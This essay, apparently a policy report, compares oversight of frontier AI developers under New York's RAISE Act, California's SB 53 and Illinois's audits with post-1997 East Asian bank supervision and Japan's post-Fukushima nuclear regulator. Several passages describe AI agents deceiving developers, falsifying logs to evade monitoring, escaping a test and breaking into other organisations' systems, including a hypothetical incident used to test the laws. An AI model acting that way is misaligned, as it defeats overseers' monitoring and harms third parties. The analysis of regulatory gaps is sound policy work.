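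| Gives public reasons | Almost nothing since June 2026 | Often, but no verdicts on releases |
| Confronts costly targets | No known case | Publishes unwelcome results, cannot block a release |

CAISI may be doing better than its column suggests. Its staff were capable of excellent work in 2025, and they have continued to test models since the White House silenced them. Its secret advice could be influencing both companies and the president, but a centre doing nothing useful would now look much the same from outside.

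AISI's publications are good evidence that its staff test models seriously, but they also show that it spreads its effort widely. Besides dangerous capabilities, it has studied AI's effects on productivity, what chatbots tell voters and models' tendency to flatter users. Some of this work is valuable, and a research institute can reasonably choose its own subjects, but each project takes skilled people away from tests like Zero Energy, which now go out of date within months.

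The institute also does not judge whether a company should release a model. The government said that AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* was not meant to make policy recommendations. This restraint probably helps keep developers cooperative. It also leaves decisions to elected politicians, but British ministers have no special power to act on a bad test result either, so in practice the developer decides.

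The hardest case for either body would be if it found, a week before a planned launch, that a model was too dangerous to release, and the developer disagreed. AISI could warn ministers and perhaps the public, but it would risk losing access to the company's next model. CAISI could tell the White House, which might put pressure on the company or decide that the launch mattered more.

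## New York's new AI office, and the different choices of California and Illinois

While the federal government relied on voluntary testing, three American states passed laws that bind frontier AI developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers, all three impose broadly similar duties, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents. The states differ on who should check what the companies write. New York is building a specialised office inside its financial regulator, California left the work to its emergency agency and its Attorney General, and Illinois requires independent audits.

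### How New York set up its office

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it. The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, uses California's thresholds, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A frontier developer is "large" if its annual revenue is above $500 million.

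The rewritten act put the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers. Spangler (2026) reported on 21 September, in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, that the office's first full-time employee is Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who ran compliance at an AI security company and teaches the subject at Fordham. DFS staff who know cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and the state promised more full-time hires within months, according to WRFA.

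Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ* reports that the budget for implementing the act is $10.4 million, which has to cover both staff and computer systems, and that the state had not said how large the office would eventually be. The federal testing centre gets about the same amount. DIGIT may be able to do more with its money, because reading reports costs much less than testing models.

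The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, seven weeks before the registration deadline. That is a reasonable pace for an office with so few people, but it leaves little time to decide what counts as a good submission before the first ones arrive.

### What the office can require

The text of the act, which the New York State Senate publishes, gives developers several duties towards the office:

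- Large developers must register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew the registration every two years. They have to name their main owners and three people whom the office can contact.
- They must send a confidential summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
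- All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
- Large developers share the office's running costs.

The fees could give DIGIT some political protection, since a future legislature would save little by cutting an office the industry pays for. The fees need not make DIGIT dependent on the companies it oversees, because those companies can't legally refuse to pay or take their business elsewhere.

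The duty to report on internal use covers activity that the EU's AI Act may miss because of its exemption for testing. But New York's act lets a developer follow a different schedule for its summaries if it proposes one and the office agrees. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* already advises clients to consider asking to file less often. The office's answer to the first such request will be an early sign of how seriously it takes the summaries.

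DIGIT can also write rules, which California's agencies mostly cannot do under SB 53. For instance, it could require developers to send it their safety frameworks directly or to provide more information after an incident. New York's act gives it no express power to inspect a company, demand internal records, test a model or delay a release. Reporting rules would not fully make up for that, because a company would still choose the evidence behind each report.

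DIGIT also cannot impose most of the penalties. It can fine a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to register or to correct false information, which adds up to $365,000 over a year. Only the Attorney General can sue for the larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These apply to large developers that fail to report an incident, mislead the public about catastrophic risk, publish inadequate documents or break their own frameworks. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents but do not face these fines.

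The fines are very small for the largest companies. The imaginary firm in the earlier deterrence example gained €50 million for each week it brought a release forward, so it would profit from skipping a required evaluation even if New York were certain to catch it and impose the full $3 million fine. Most of the deterrence would have to come from bad publicity, a lawsuit under another law or the loss of a large customer.

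### A financial regulator with few AI specialists

DFS is known for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement, which Jones Walker contrasts with California's choice of an emergency agency. Davis Wright Tremaine expects that DFS may try to lead on AI as it has on cybersecurity for almost a decade. There is a good case for using an existing regulator, because it has investigators, lawyers and procedures from the first day, and companies have seen it punish others. Its staff also know how to compare what a company promised with what it did, as the state would need to do to show that a developer broke its own safety framework.

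However, this reputation will help less than it seems, because the Attorney General brings the important cases. DFS can write the rules, collect the reports and refer suspicious ones to the Attorney General, but it cannot decide to seek a $3 million penalty. Both offices also have to agree that a case is worth pursuing, and each could reasonably expect the other to find the problem first.

Investigating a data breach also takes different expertise from judging whether an AI model could help somebody make a biological weapon. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that DFS had hired its first chief technology officer as part of an overhaul begun in 2022. Much of the overhaul was about handling complaints, licences and examinations more efficiently. Gilman's compliance background suits an office that has to set up reporting, but somebody else will have to judge the science. If the staff remain mostly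 lawyers and bank examiners, they may concentrate on missing documents and late reports, as Wilson's account of bureaucracy would predict.

New York is relying mainly on the Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, a state university, for technical expertise. The centre started with a $30 million gift and $25 million from the state (SUNY, 2026), more than five times DIGIT's reported budget. More than 80 scientists will contribute, using computers from a $500 million public-private partnership, and the centre will help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. University scientists can do this work without giving up their careers, so the state can use the expertise of people it could never hire.

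Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. This is a serious weakness. The centre could usefully test a released model and show that a published claim was false, but it could not examine an unreleased model or the logs of an escape from an internal test. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal powers either, but developers voluntarily let it see some of this material. Binghamton may have to earn similar trust, and its role in reviewing frameworks for a regulator could make companies more cautious about cooperating.

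Attorney General Letitia James is building a separate team, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. She announced it on 17 November and named Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, to lead it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit was still hiring lawyers ten days later and appears to be the first state enforcement team to focus only on AI, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

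James had already invited workers at AI companies to report dangerous or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*. This may be the cheapest way to make up for DIGIT's lack of inspection powers. The state could learn more from one employee who knows that a quarterly summary left out an alarming test than from reading the summary carefully. But whistleblowers cannot replace routine checks, since they tend to come forward when something has already gone badly wrong and they are willing to risk their careers over it.

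The ASSET Unit also covers chatbots, data privacy, digital scams and online safety, and has to help investigators elsewhere in the office, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Scams and harm to children produce many more complaints than catastrophic risk does, so frontier developers could easily get only a small share of the unit's time.

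### California's first year without a regulator

SB 53 created no dedicated regulator. Developers report incidents within 15 days to California's Office of Emergency Services, which usually deals with wildfires and earthquakes, and the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The law keeps incident reports confidential, and the office's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. The public therefore cannot tell how many reports arrived in 2026 or whether anybody followed them up.

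The first public dispute over the law came within six weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI said in its safety report for the model that this was the first release it was treating as "High" capability in cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out.

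OpenAI's framework called for safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed this model lacked that ability.

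OpenAI may always have intended its reading of the sentence. However, in the same safety report it advertised the model's ability to take on long-running tasks, so it needed to explain where a long task ended and long-range independence began. A technically competent regulator could have asked for the test results behind that distinction, published a decision, and told OpenAI to rewrite the sentence before its next release. Nobody in California has that job, and no state body has publicly ruled on who was right.

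The dispute also shows a problem with making companies obey rules that they write themselves. A company takes on more legal risk by making precise promises than by making vague ones, which are easier to defend in court. New York's act has the same weakness. It forbids misleading statements but excuses those that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and it lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Frameworks could therefore become vaguer through annual updates, which would reduce companies' legal risk but make the frameworks less informative. DIGIT might be able to prevent this by writing rules about how specific a framework has to be, but California's agencies would probably need a new law to do so.

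California was much more forceful after the attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and then served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it had strengthened safeguards across its research systems, notified affected organisations and continued to review what its models had done (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

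In mid-November Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that the suit also accuses OpenAI of being a public nuisance.

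California has no AI regulator, but it took OpenAI, one of the largest developers, to court about four months after the incident, before the EU had opened formal proceedings. Confronting OpenAI is politically risky for a California politician because the company has its headquarters in San Francisco. The case is good evidence that a determined prosecutor with general powers can do more than a specialised office with weak powers.

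It is weaker evidence that SB 53 works. Legal 500 notes that state attorneys general have generally relied on broader consumer protection law when AI agents have broken into other organisations' systems. Deception and public nuisance claims long predate frontier AI, and they could cover conduct during testing without any dispute over when a model entered the market. SB 53 may still help indirectly, because published safety frameworks give prosecutors more promises to compare with a company's conduct.

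A lawsuit also comes after the damage. Mondaq's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* notes that many attorneys general are elected and have an incentive to respond to problems that voters care about. That gives them a reason to act after an AI has attacked a well-known company, but much less reason to spend months on an obscure safeguard that nobody has yet seen fail, like the one in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. Bonta's office has at least begun to strengthen its AI expertise, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. That expertise would make such cases easier to bring.

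### Illinois and the case for private auditors

Illinois requires large developers to undergo independent audits of their safety compliance. This partly resembles the private governance of frontier AI that the policy analyst Dean Ball argued for in 2025. Under his proposal, government would authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that chose to take part. In return, the developers would get some protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. One attraction is that private bodies can hire experts more easily than government can. Illinois's audits are mandatory, but they will still test whether this is true.

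The evidence on hiring mostly supports Ball. METR has raised far more money than either the federal testing centre or New York's office has, and the EU AI Office has struggled to hire. But Britain's government institute has recruited well with flexible pay, and Binghamton is borrowing university scientists. Freedom from civil service rules seems to matter more than private status, and a legislature could give a public body that freedom.

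Whether auditors will report what they find is a harder question. An auditor chosen and paid by a company has a reason to please it, and there are so few large frontier developers that an auditing firm could lose much of its business by losing one. The best evidence comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were often higher. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, in which they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

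The experiment suggests that audits can work well if the company doesn't control the auditor's income and somebody checks the auditor's work. The safety of an AI model is much harder to measure twice than smokestack emissions, though, so repeat checks on AI auditors would require more judgement and money. Private auditing can reduce the number of specialists a state needs, but the state would still need some to tell a rigorous audit from a lenient one.

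METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it still depended on the company for permission to enter and to publish its evidence. A legal duty to have an audit means the company must let an auditor in, but it leaves open how much the auditor sees and whether the auditor can tell the state about something the company would rather leave out.

Compliance audits can also suffer from means-ends decoupling, since a company that follows a weak framework will pass easily. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, a good auditor might have told OpenAI months earlier that a crucial sentence could be read two ways, but a lenient one could have accepted OpenAI's reading and given the company a certificate to show its critics.

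### One incident under the three laws

Suppose a large developer is testing an AI agent on its own computers in February 2027. The agent falsifies its activity logs to evade the company's monitoring, reaches the internet and copies customer records from another business. Nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to $20 million.

The company's lawyers first have to decide whether this is a critical safety incident, which New York and California define in much the same way. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk requires far more damage than $20 million. The fourth category, a model deceiving its developer to subvert its controls, applies only if the test was not designed to provoke the deception and the behaviour shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Lawyers could reasonably disagree about what that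 phrase means. Without the falsified logs, the company might well have no duty to report the break-in.

Once the lawyers conclude that the incident counts, the company has three days to report it to DIGIT. California's Office of Emergency Services may hear later, since its limit is 15 days. The earlier notice could matter if the agent is still active or other companies run the same model. But three days is a short time to understand what an agent did, so New York will probably get a less detailed report than California does. The act allows the company to amend its report later but doesn't require it to.

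Checking the company's account would be difficult in both states. DIGIT has to review the report, but it cannot order the company to hand over logs to verify a claim such as that the agent left no copies of itself behind. It can pass the report to the Attorney General, who can subpoena documents and compel testimony. California's Attorney General can do the same and has used this authority on OpenAI. The Binghamton scientists could study the released version of the model, if there is one, but it may behave quite differently from the one that escaped.

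Illinois also requires incident reporting, but its auditor might be most useful some months later, when it could compare what the company told the states with the company's internal records. This would be the only routine check by an outsider with access to those records. Its value would depend on how closely the audit covers incidents and whether anyone in state government reads the result.

New York's act sets no fine for the break-in itself. If the company reported late, misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own framework, New York could seek $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other two, or $7 million in total. A company that had promised little and reported on time might owe nothing under the act. Both attorneys general could still use broader laws. New York's attorney general has mentioned the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows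 civil claims over hacking. California's suit against OpenAI will help show how far nuisance and deception claims can go.

### The threat from Washington

In December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The order created a Justice Department task force to bring these cases. The task force had taken no public action against any state law by February 2026, according to Mondaq's *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push*, but Davis Wright Tremaine considers New York's and California's laws prime targets. In September a White House official told Spangler that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy.

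An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Overriding one would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. The threat can still hurt recruitment before then. Gailmard and Patty's model implies that experts will be less willing to join an office if a judge might soon abolish its work, and DIGIT already competes with employers that pay much more. This effect is plausible but unproven. New York has hired Gilman, announced the ASSET Unit and opened its portal while under the threat, and some people may want to join because the federal government is doing so little.

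The effect on enforcement may be larger. A developer facing a penalty under the RAISE Act could argue that federal law overrides the Act, which would turn a simple case about a late report into years of constitutional litigation. Companies that expect this will give the fines even less weight. Prosecutors also have a reason to rely on older consumer protection laws, which are harder to attack as AI regulation. Relying on those laws would protect the public to some extent, but leave the new duties on frameworks and quarterly summaries largely untested.

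Congress could also pass a stronger federal law, and Crowell & Moring writes that the majorities elected in November 2026 have promised to act on AI. The RAISE Act partly provides for this by letting DIGIT accept federal incident reports in place of state ones if the federal standard is at least as strict. Developers would then have to send DIGIT copies.

If the federal government overrode the state laws, New York would lose the most. The act gives DIGIT the task of implementing it, so the state would have to find other work for DIGIT's staff. The ASSET Unit could continue its work on chatbots, scams and privacy. California built almost nothing for SB 53, and its Attorney General could continue suing OpenAI for deception and public nuisance.

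## East Asian bank supervisors after the 1997 financial crisis

The AI offices are too new for anyone to know whether they will change how developers behave, but East Asia's bank supervisors have a much longer record. Thailand stopped defending its currency in July 1997, and within months the crisis had spread to Indonesia, Malaysia and South Korea. Many banks in the four countries collapsed or needed a state rescue. All four governments then adopted international standards for supervising banks and running companies. Walter (2008) found in *Governing finance* that much of the resulting compliance was cosmetic, or "mock".

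### Why the pressure came from abroad

Western officials mostly blamed the crisis on bad domestic governance. Governments had steered credit to favoured companies, and banks had lent freely because they expected the state to cover their losses. Some economists put more blame on foreign capital that had rushed in and out of the region, though they came to accept that weak supervision had contributed. The IMF, the World Bank and the G7 governments wanted the affected countries to replace supervision based on personal relationships with rules that applied to everybody.

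*When do governments implement voluntary codes and standards?* (Walter 2004) lists twelve sets of key standards, on subjects from accounting to money laundering. In September 1997, the Basel Committee, a group of bank regulators from rich countries, issued one of the most important sets, the 25 Core Principles for bank supervision. Under the first principle, supervisors should have political independence, enforcement powers, legal protection and enough money.

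Indonesia, Korea and Thailand accepted reforms as conditions of IMF loans. Malaysia refused the IMF's help but ended up with similar policies. The IMF also expected investors to reward countries that met the standards, and it and the World Bank offered assessments to help investors judge which countries did. But a country could refuse an assessment or keep the result secret. By February 2004, Korea had published nine assessments, while Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand had published none.

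### Korea's new supervisor

Malaysia left its central bank in charge of supervision, while Indonesia and Thailand set up agencies to deal with failed lenders. Korea rebuilt its whole supervisory system, according to *Financial Standardization in Comparative Perspective* (Varga 2009), a master's thesis that draws heavily on Walter's book. The Financial Supervisory Commission (FSC), which opened in April 1998, made policy and oversaw the restructuring of banks and companies. In January 1999 Korea merged its four existing supervisors into the Financial Supervisory Service, which carried out the FSC's policies. The new system therefore had experienced staff almost from the start, and fees from the firms it supervised covered part of its costs.

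In June 1998, two months after it opened, the FSC closed five of the twelve banks that had missed the minimum capital ratio. It let the other seven continue under restructuring plans.

But the FSC was not independent of the government. The president appointed its executives, and its chair sat in the cabinet and, until 2008, also ran the Financial Supervisory Service. When Daewoo and Hyundai, Korea's two biggest family-controlled conglomerates (chaebol), got into financial trouble, the government pressed banks to extend the conglomerates' loans, and nationalised banks lent them more. The president's office defended this as necessary to save companies in strategic industries.

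### Mock compliance

Walter's explanation depends on who pays for a rule and who can see whether anyone obeys it:

1. Strict bank rules hurt a few powerful groups immediately. Weak banks have to raise money or close, and the companies that depend on them lose credit. The benefit is a more stable economy, which is spread across everyone and comes later.
2. The government also has to satisfy the IMF and foreign investors, who want it to adopt the rules.
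3. If the government adopts the rules and its supervisors then go easy on the banks, it can satisfy both sides. This works only while outsiders find it hard to see what supervisors are doing.

Mock compliance is therefore most likely where real compliance is burdensome and hard to check. It is a form of decoupling aimed at foreign lenders. A severe crisis makes mock compliance more tempting by increasing both foreign pressure to comply and the domestic burden of doing so.

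Walter's 2004 paper tests this by comparing two standards. One requires governments to publish economic data, which costs banks and companies little, and the IMF's website shows which countries meet it. By the end of 2003, eight of the ten major East Asian economies met this standard, but none had fully adopted the other, international accounting standards, which are expensive for companies and hard for outsiders to check.

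The comparison only partly fits the theory. Cost and visibility both differ between the two standards, so it cannot show which of them mattered. And if governments can easily fake compliance with accounting standards, the theory suggests they should have adopted those standards on paper, but they mostly did not. Walter attributes this to fairly weak foreign pressure over accounting. That is plausible, but it means mock compliance also requires someone to press hard for the rule.

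Bank capital is a better example because foreign pressure was strong. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything. The Basel rules required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of their assets, weighted by risk. Walter compared banks' official capital ratios with grades from the rating agency Moody's, which run from A to E and exclude any help a bank might get from the state.

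| Country | Official capital ratio, early 2002 | Moody's grade, March 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 19.3% | E |
| Thailand | 13.1% | D- |
| Malaysia | 12.6% | D+ |
| South Korea | 10.8% | D- |
| United States | 12.4% | B |
| Singapore | 27.4% | B |

Indonesia's banks had much higher official capital ratios than American ones, yet Moody's gave them its lowest grade. Lenient supervision does not explain the whole gap, because Moody's grades cover more than capital and Indonesia had recapitalized its banks with government bonds, which the official ratio counted as riskless. Still, Thai and Malaysian banks also had slightly higher official ratios than American banks, and Moody's graded the Thai and Malaysian banks far lower.

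Moody's evidently recognized that the banks were weak, so outsiders could see the weakness even if they could not see which rules supervisors were bending. Investors may not have cared much. Walter argues in his book that they will tolerate mock compliance as long as they expect the government to bail out local companies.

### How a bad loan becomes a good one

Most of the region adopted the standard rule that a loan counts as bad once payments are three months late. A bank then has to set money aside for the expected loss, which reduces its capital. Thailand had this rule but also let banks upgrade a bad loan when the borrower signed an agreement to restructure the debt.

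Suppose a bank has 100 million baht of capital and 1 billion baht of loans, so its capital ratio is 10 percent. A property company that owes the bank 100 million baht stops paying. The stages below follow the Thai rules, but the amounts are invented.

| Stage | Class of loan | Set aside | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company has stopped paying | Doubtful | 50 million | 5.3% |
| It signs a restructuring agreement | Substandard | 20 million | 8.2% |
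| It makes three monthly payments | Performing | 1 million | 9.9% |

At the first stage the bank is well below the 8 percent minimum and needs new capital. The bank returns above the minimum when the company signs, before the company has repaid anything. The United States required six months of payments before a bank could treat such a loan as performing. In April 2000 Thailand relaxed its rule further, letting banks treat some loans as performing as soon as the borrower signed.

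Banks could also subtract much of the value of a loan's collateral from the amount they had to set aside for losses. Thailand's central bank defined that value as the probable price under "normal market conditions", but most collateral was property, which was hard to sell, and the courts were slow to let banks seize it.

Restructuring is often sensible, because a company in temporary difficulty may repay more if it survives. But the Bank of Thailand's own figures showed that many restructured loans soon turned bad again. Unlike Indonesian banks, Thai banks did not have to report how much restructured debt they counted as performing.

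The best evidence of the effect comes from Thai Danu Bank, which was owned by the Singaporean bank DBS. Singapore's regulator required DBS to report how the Thai loans would be classified under Singapore's rules. At the end of 2001, 5.8 percent of them were bad under Thai rules and 27.7 percent under Singapore's. Thai Danu was solvent under Thai rules but insolvent under Singapore's. Walter found very similar results at another Singaporean-owned bank in Thailand. The two banks may not be typical of the country, but the comparison is unusually reliable because it applies both sets of rules to the same loans on the same date.

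Thai Danu may have obeyed Thai law, because the rules' exceptions were lenient. An inspector checking the bank against those rules would then have found no violation. An outsider checking only whether Thailand had the three-month rule would also have found no problem.

Walter accepts that leniency of this kind, known as regulatory forbearance, may sometimes be the only workable policy. Strict rules during the crisis could have closed most of a country's banks and cut off credit to healthy companies. But when a government hides its forbearance, it is hard to tell whether it is using the delay to fix the banks or to avoid fixing them. The IMF was also pressing Indonesia, Korea and Thailand to deregulate finance further, which is dangerous if the stricter supervision exists mainly on paper.

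### Results in the four countries

Walter's book covers only bank supervision in Indonesia, corporate governance in Thailand, both in Malaysia, and both plus financial disclosure in Korea. There was no common score for actual compliance, so Walter compared the written rules with how regulators and firms behaved. This method leaves room for judgement.

Korea eventually went further than the others on classifying bad loans. It tightened the rules formally in April 1998, but practice stayed loose. In August 1999, when the British bank HSBC wanted to buy Seoul Bank and apply international standards to its loans, the head of Korea's Financial Supervisory Commission (FSC) called this "irrational". That December the FSC made banks adopt a strict American-style system, and more bad loans came to light.

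Korea also cut the maximum that a bank could lend to one chaebol from 45 to 25 percent of the bank's capital. But banks could exceed the new limit until the end of 2002 for "unavoidable reasons", and the state-owned Korea Development Bank, the biggest lender to the chaebol, had until the end of 2004 to comply. As with the Thai loan rules, the exceptions applied where the rule would have hurt most.

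In Malaysia, finance minister Anwar Ibrahim supported stricter supervision, and the central bank was examining banks more often. This threatened politically favoured companies that had accumulated many of the bad loans. Prime Minister Mahathir sacked Anwar in September 1998, and that same month Malaysia loosened its definitions of a bad loan and introduced minimum lending targets. Varga reports that banks still used the older, stricter definitions, so for a time they were more careful than their regulator required.

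On corporate governance, however, Malaysia did better than Korea. It had required independent directors and audit committees before the crisis, so the new standards required smaller changes. Korea required large listed companies to fill half their board seats with independent directors, but the families that controlled these companies usually had a large say in choosing those directors. Foreign and domestic investors pushed for more reform, while the chaebol, Korea's family-controlled conglomerates, used their influence in parliament and the press to resist.

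### Korea and Indonesia

Korea had a capable civil service, and President Kim Dae-jung wanted to weaken the chaebol, which he blamed for the crisis. Foreigners were also buying into Korean banks, and international banks tend to apply the same loan standards in all their subsidiaries. Indonesia began with fairly modern banking rules that officials hardly enforced. In November 1997 it closed 16 banks, including one partly owned by a son of President Suharto, but the son was soon back in business through another bank.

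Capacity, political backing and market scrutiny were therefore all stronger in Korea, so comparing the two countries cannot show which mattered most. Changes within each country are more informative. The FSC could hardly have become much more competent between August and December 1999, but Daewoo collapsed that year, which left less to protect by hiding its bad loans. That suggests politics and cost mattered more than competence, although new foreign owners may also have made a difference.

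Indonesia is more surprising because its banks largely ignored the rules under Suharto's strong government, then became cautious and mostly law-abiding under much weaker ones. In *From Recklessness to Prudence*, Leach (2015) studied how the banks changed between 1997 and 2008, using interviews with bankers and central bank staff, along with published data. Leach argues that bankers, regulators and others were adjusting to new circumstances and to each other, and that no single authority forced the change.

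This is hard to reconcile with the view that good supervision depends mainly on state strength. It fits Walter's account better, since the crisis had ruined many of the owners who would have fought strict rules. But there may be a simpler explanation, that the banks behaved well because they had just lived through a disaster. In that case, their good behaviour in 2007 is weak evidence of what supervisors would have done if the banks had resisted.

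### Later evidence on Basel rules

Chey (2006), in *Compliance with international regulatory regimes*, examined the Basel capital rules in Japan, Korea and Taiwan from 1988 to 2003. All three countries complied formally for most of that time. Japan's compliance was always cosmetic, but Taiwan complied in substance in the early 1990s, and Korea did so in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Market pressure helped produce formal compliance but was not enough for substantive compliance, which needed domestic enforcement. This finding supports Walter, and Chey's more favourable view of Korea is compatible with the reforms of December 1999.

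Countries have also adopted Basel standards without a crisis or an IMF loan. Jones (2020), in *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries*, covers eleven countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, and finds that regulators and large banks often want the newest standards to help their reputation abroad. Few of these countries adopted the whole package; some adopted parts of it, and others kept the simple rules of the 1980s. This open refusal qualifies Walter's argument, because it shows that governments don't always pretend to comply with an expensive standard. Refusal may also be the better policy, since the Basel Committee wrote the standards for huge international banks.

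Later assessments of Indonesia were more favorable than its record in the 1990s would suggest. Leach quotes the IMF's 2012 report, which found a "relatively healthy and sound banking system" despite some remaining legal weaknesses. The IMF's assessors started from the central bank's self-assessment, then read the laws and interviewed supervisors, a rating agency, an accounting firm and senior staff at six banks. This went well beyond checking whether rules existed, although interviews are a weaker test than reopening loan files. In 2024 the IMF published another detailed assessment, including the Indonesian authorities' response to its recommendations, whereas twenty years earlier Indonesia had published none.

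The IMF has reasons to soften its assessments. If it announced that a country's banks were insolvent, it could start a run on them and damage its relations with the government. Its reports may also leave out information that could move markets. A favourable assessment is therefore weaker evidence than a critical one, such as the IMF's 2003 report on Japan.

Korea's later troubles came largely from lenders other than ordinary banks. After the crisis, the authorities let banks rebuild their profits by expanding quickly into consumer credit, especially through credit card companies. In *Financial Liberalization and Regulatory Changes in Korea*, Kim (2018) blames the card boom and its collapse on hasty deregulation and weak supervision. A crisis at savings banks followed in 2011. Yet the Basel Committee, in its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme*, found that some of Korea's written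 rules for banks were stricter than the international standard. Korea could have strict bank rules and still suffer these crises because such rules do little about risks that build up elsewhere.

### Could weak capacity explain the pattern?

A simpler explanation, which leads to different expectations, is that these supervisors lacked the skill to examine large banks. In Huber and McCarty's model, officials in a weak agency also have less reason to try.

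If a lack of capacity were the whole problem, we would expect supervisors to make mistakes with strong and weak firms alike, and sometimes to be too harsh. We would also expect supervision to improve steadily as staff gained experience, and to work well in rich countries. If supervisors are instead holding back because of the economic or political consequences of enforcement, leniency should favour powerful or fragile firms, increase during slumps and change when governments change.

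Most of the evidence matches the second set of expectations. Korea adjusted its capital rules to soften the slowdowns of 1998, 2000 and 2003. Malaysia loosened its loan rules in the month it lost a reforming minister. Japan had wealth and expertise, but more than half of its major banks' core capital consisted of tax credits that they could use only if they made profits. Singapore's supervisor was not politically independent, yet Singapore complied well, probably because its banks had come through the crisis healthy enough to afford compliance.

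Capacity still matters. Chey found that domestic enforcement depended on whether the authorities could deal with banks that fell short. A supervisor that cannot close a bank without causing a panic has good reason not to discover that the bank is insolvent, so low capacity can itself discourage honesty. Walter points out that governments can also choose low capacity by underfunding an agency. In that case, a shortage of examiners would be a sign of political resistance.

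Comparing examiners' private reports with what the agency published or acted on would be the most direct way to tell the explanations apart. If the examiners missed the bad loans, the agency needed better examiners. Better examiners would not have been the remedy if they found the loans and their superiors let the bank hide them. The case of Thai Danu comes close to such a test. Its owner had calculated the bank's bad loans under both sets of rules and printed the result in its own annual report, where the Bank of Thailand could have read it.

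## Japan's nuclear regulator after Fukushima

Like Thailand's bank supervisors, Japan's nuclear regulators had warning of serious weaknesses, in their case at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the plant's power, and three reactors melted down. In 2012 Japan replaced its nuclear regulator with a new agency that had mostly the same staff but different laws and career rules. The new agency has forced running reactors to shut down and has kept others from restarting. It also spent more than ten years reviewing one plant's earthquake data without noticing that the data was falsified.

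### Safety and promotion in one ministry

The old regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between regulating and promoting the industry during their careers. Someone who ordered an expensive safety upgrade might soon work for the colleagues whose plans it had upset.

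After the accident, Japan's parliament appointed a commission of ten outsiders, who held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *a manmade accident*. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, published in July 2012, concluded that NISA's relationship with TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, amounted to regulatory capture.

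The commission found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off all the plant's electricity if it reached the level of the site. NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this but gave it no specific instructions. Regulators also knew that reactors needed reinforcement to meet newer earthquake guidelines. Instead of demanding this, they said the operator should act "autonomously", according to a passage quoted in Scientific American. TEPCO then quietly put off its final earthquake check until 2016.

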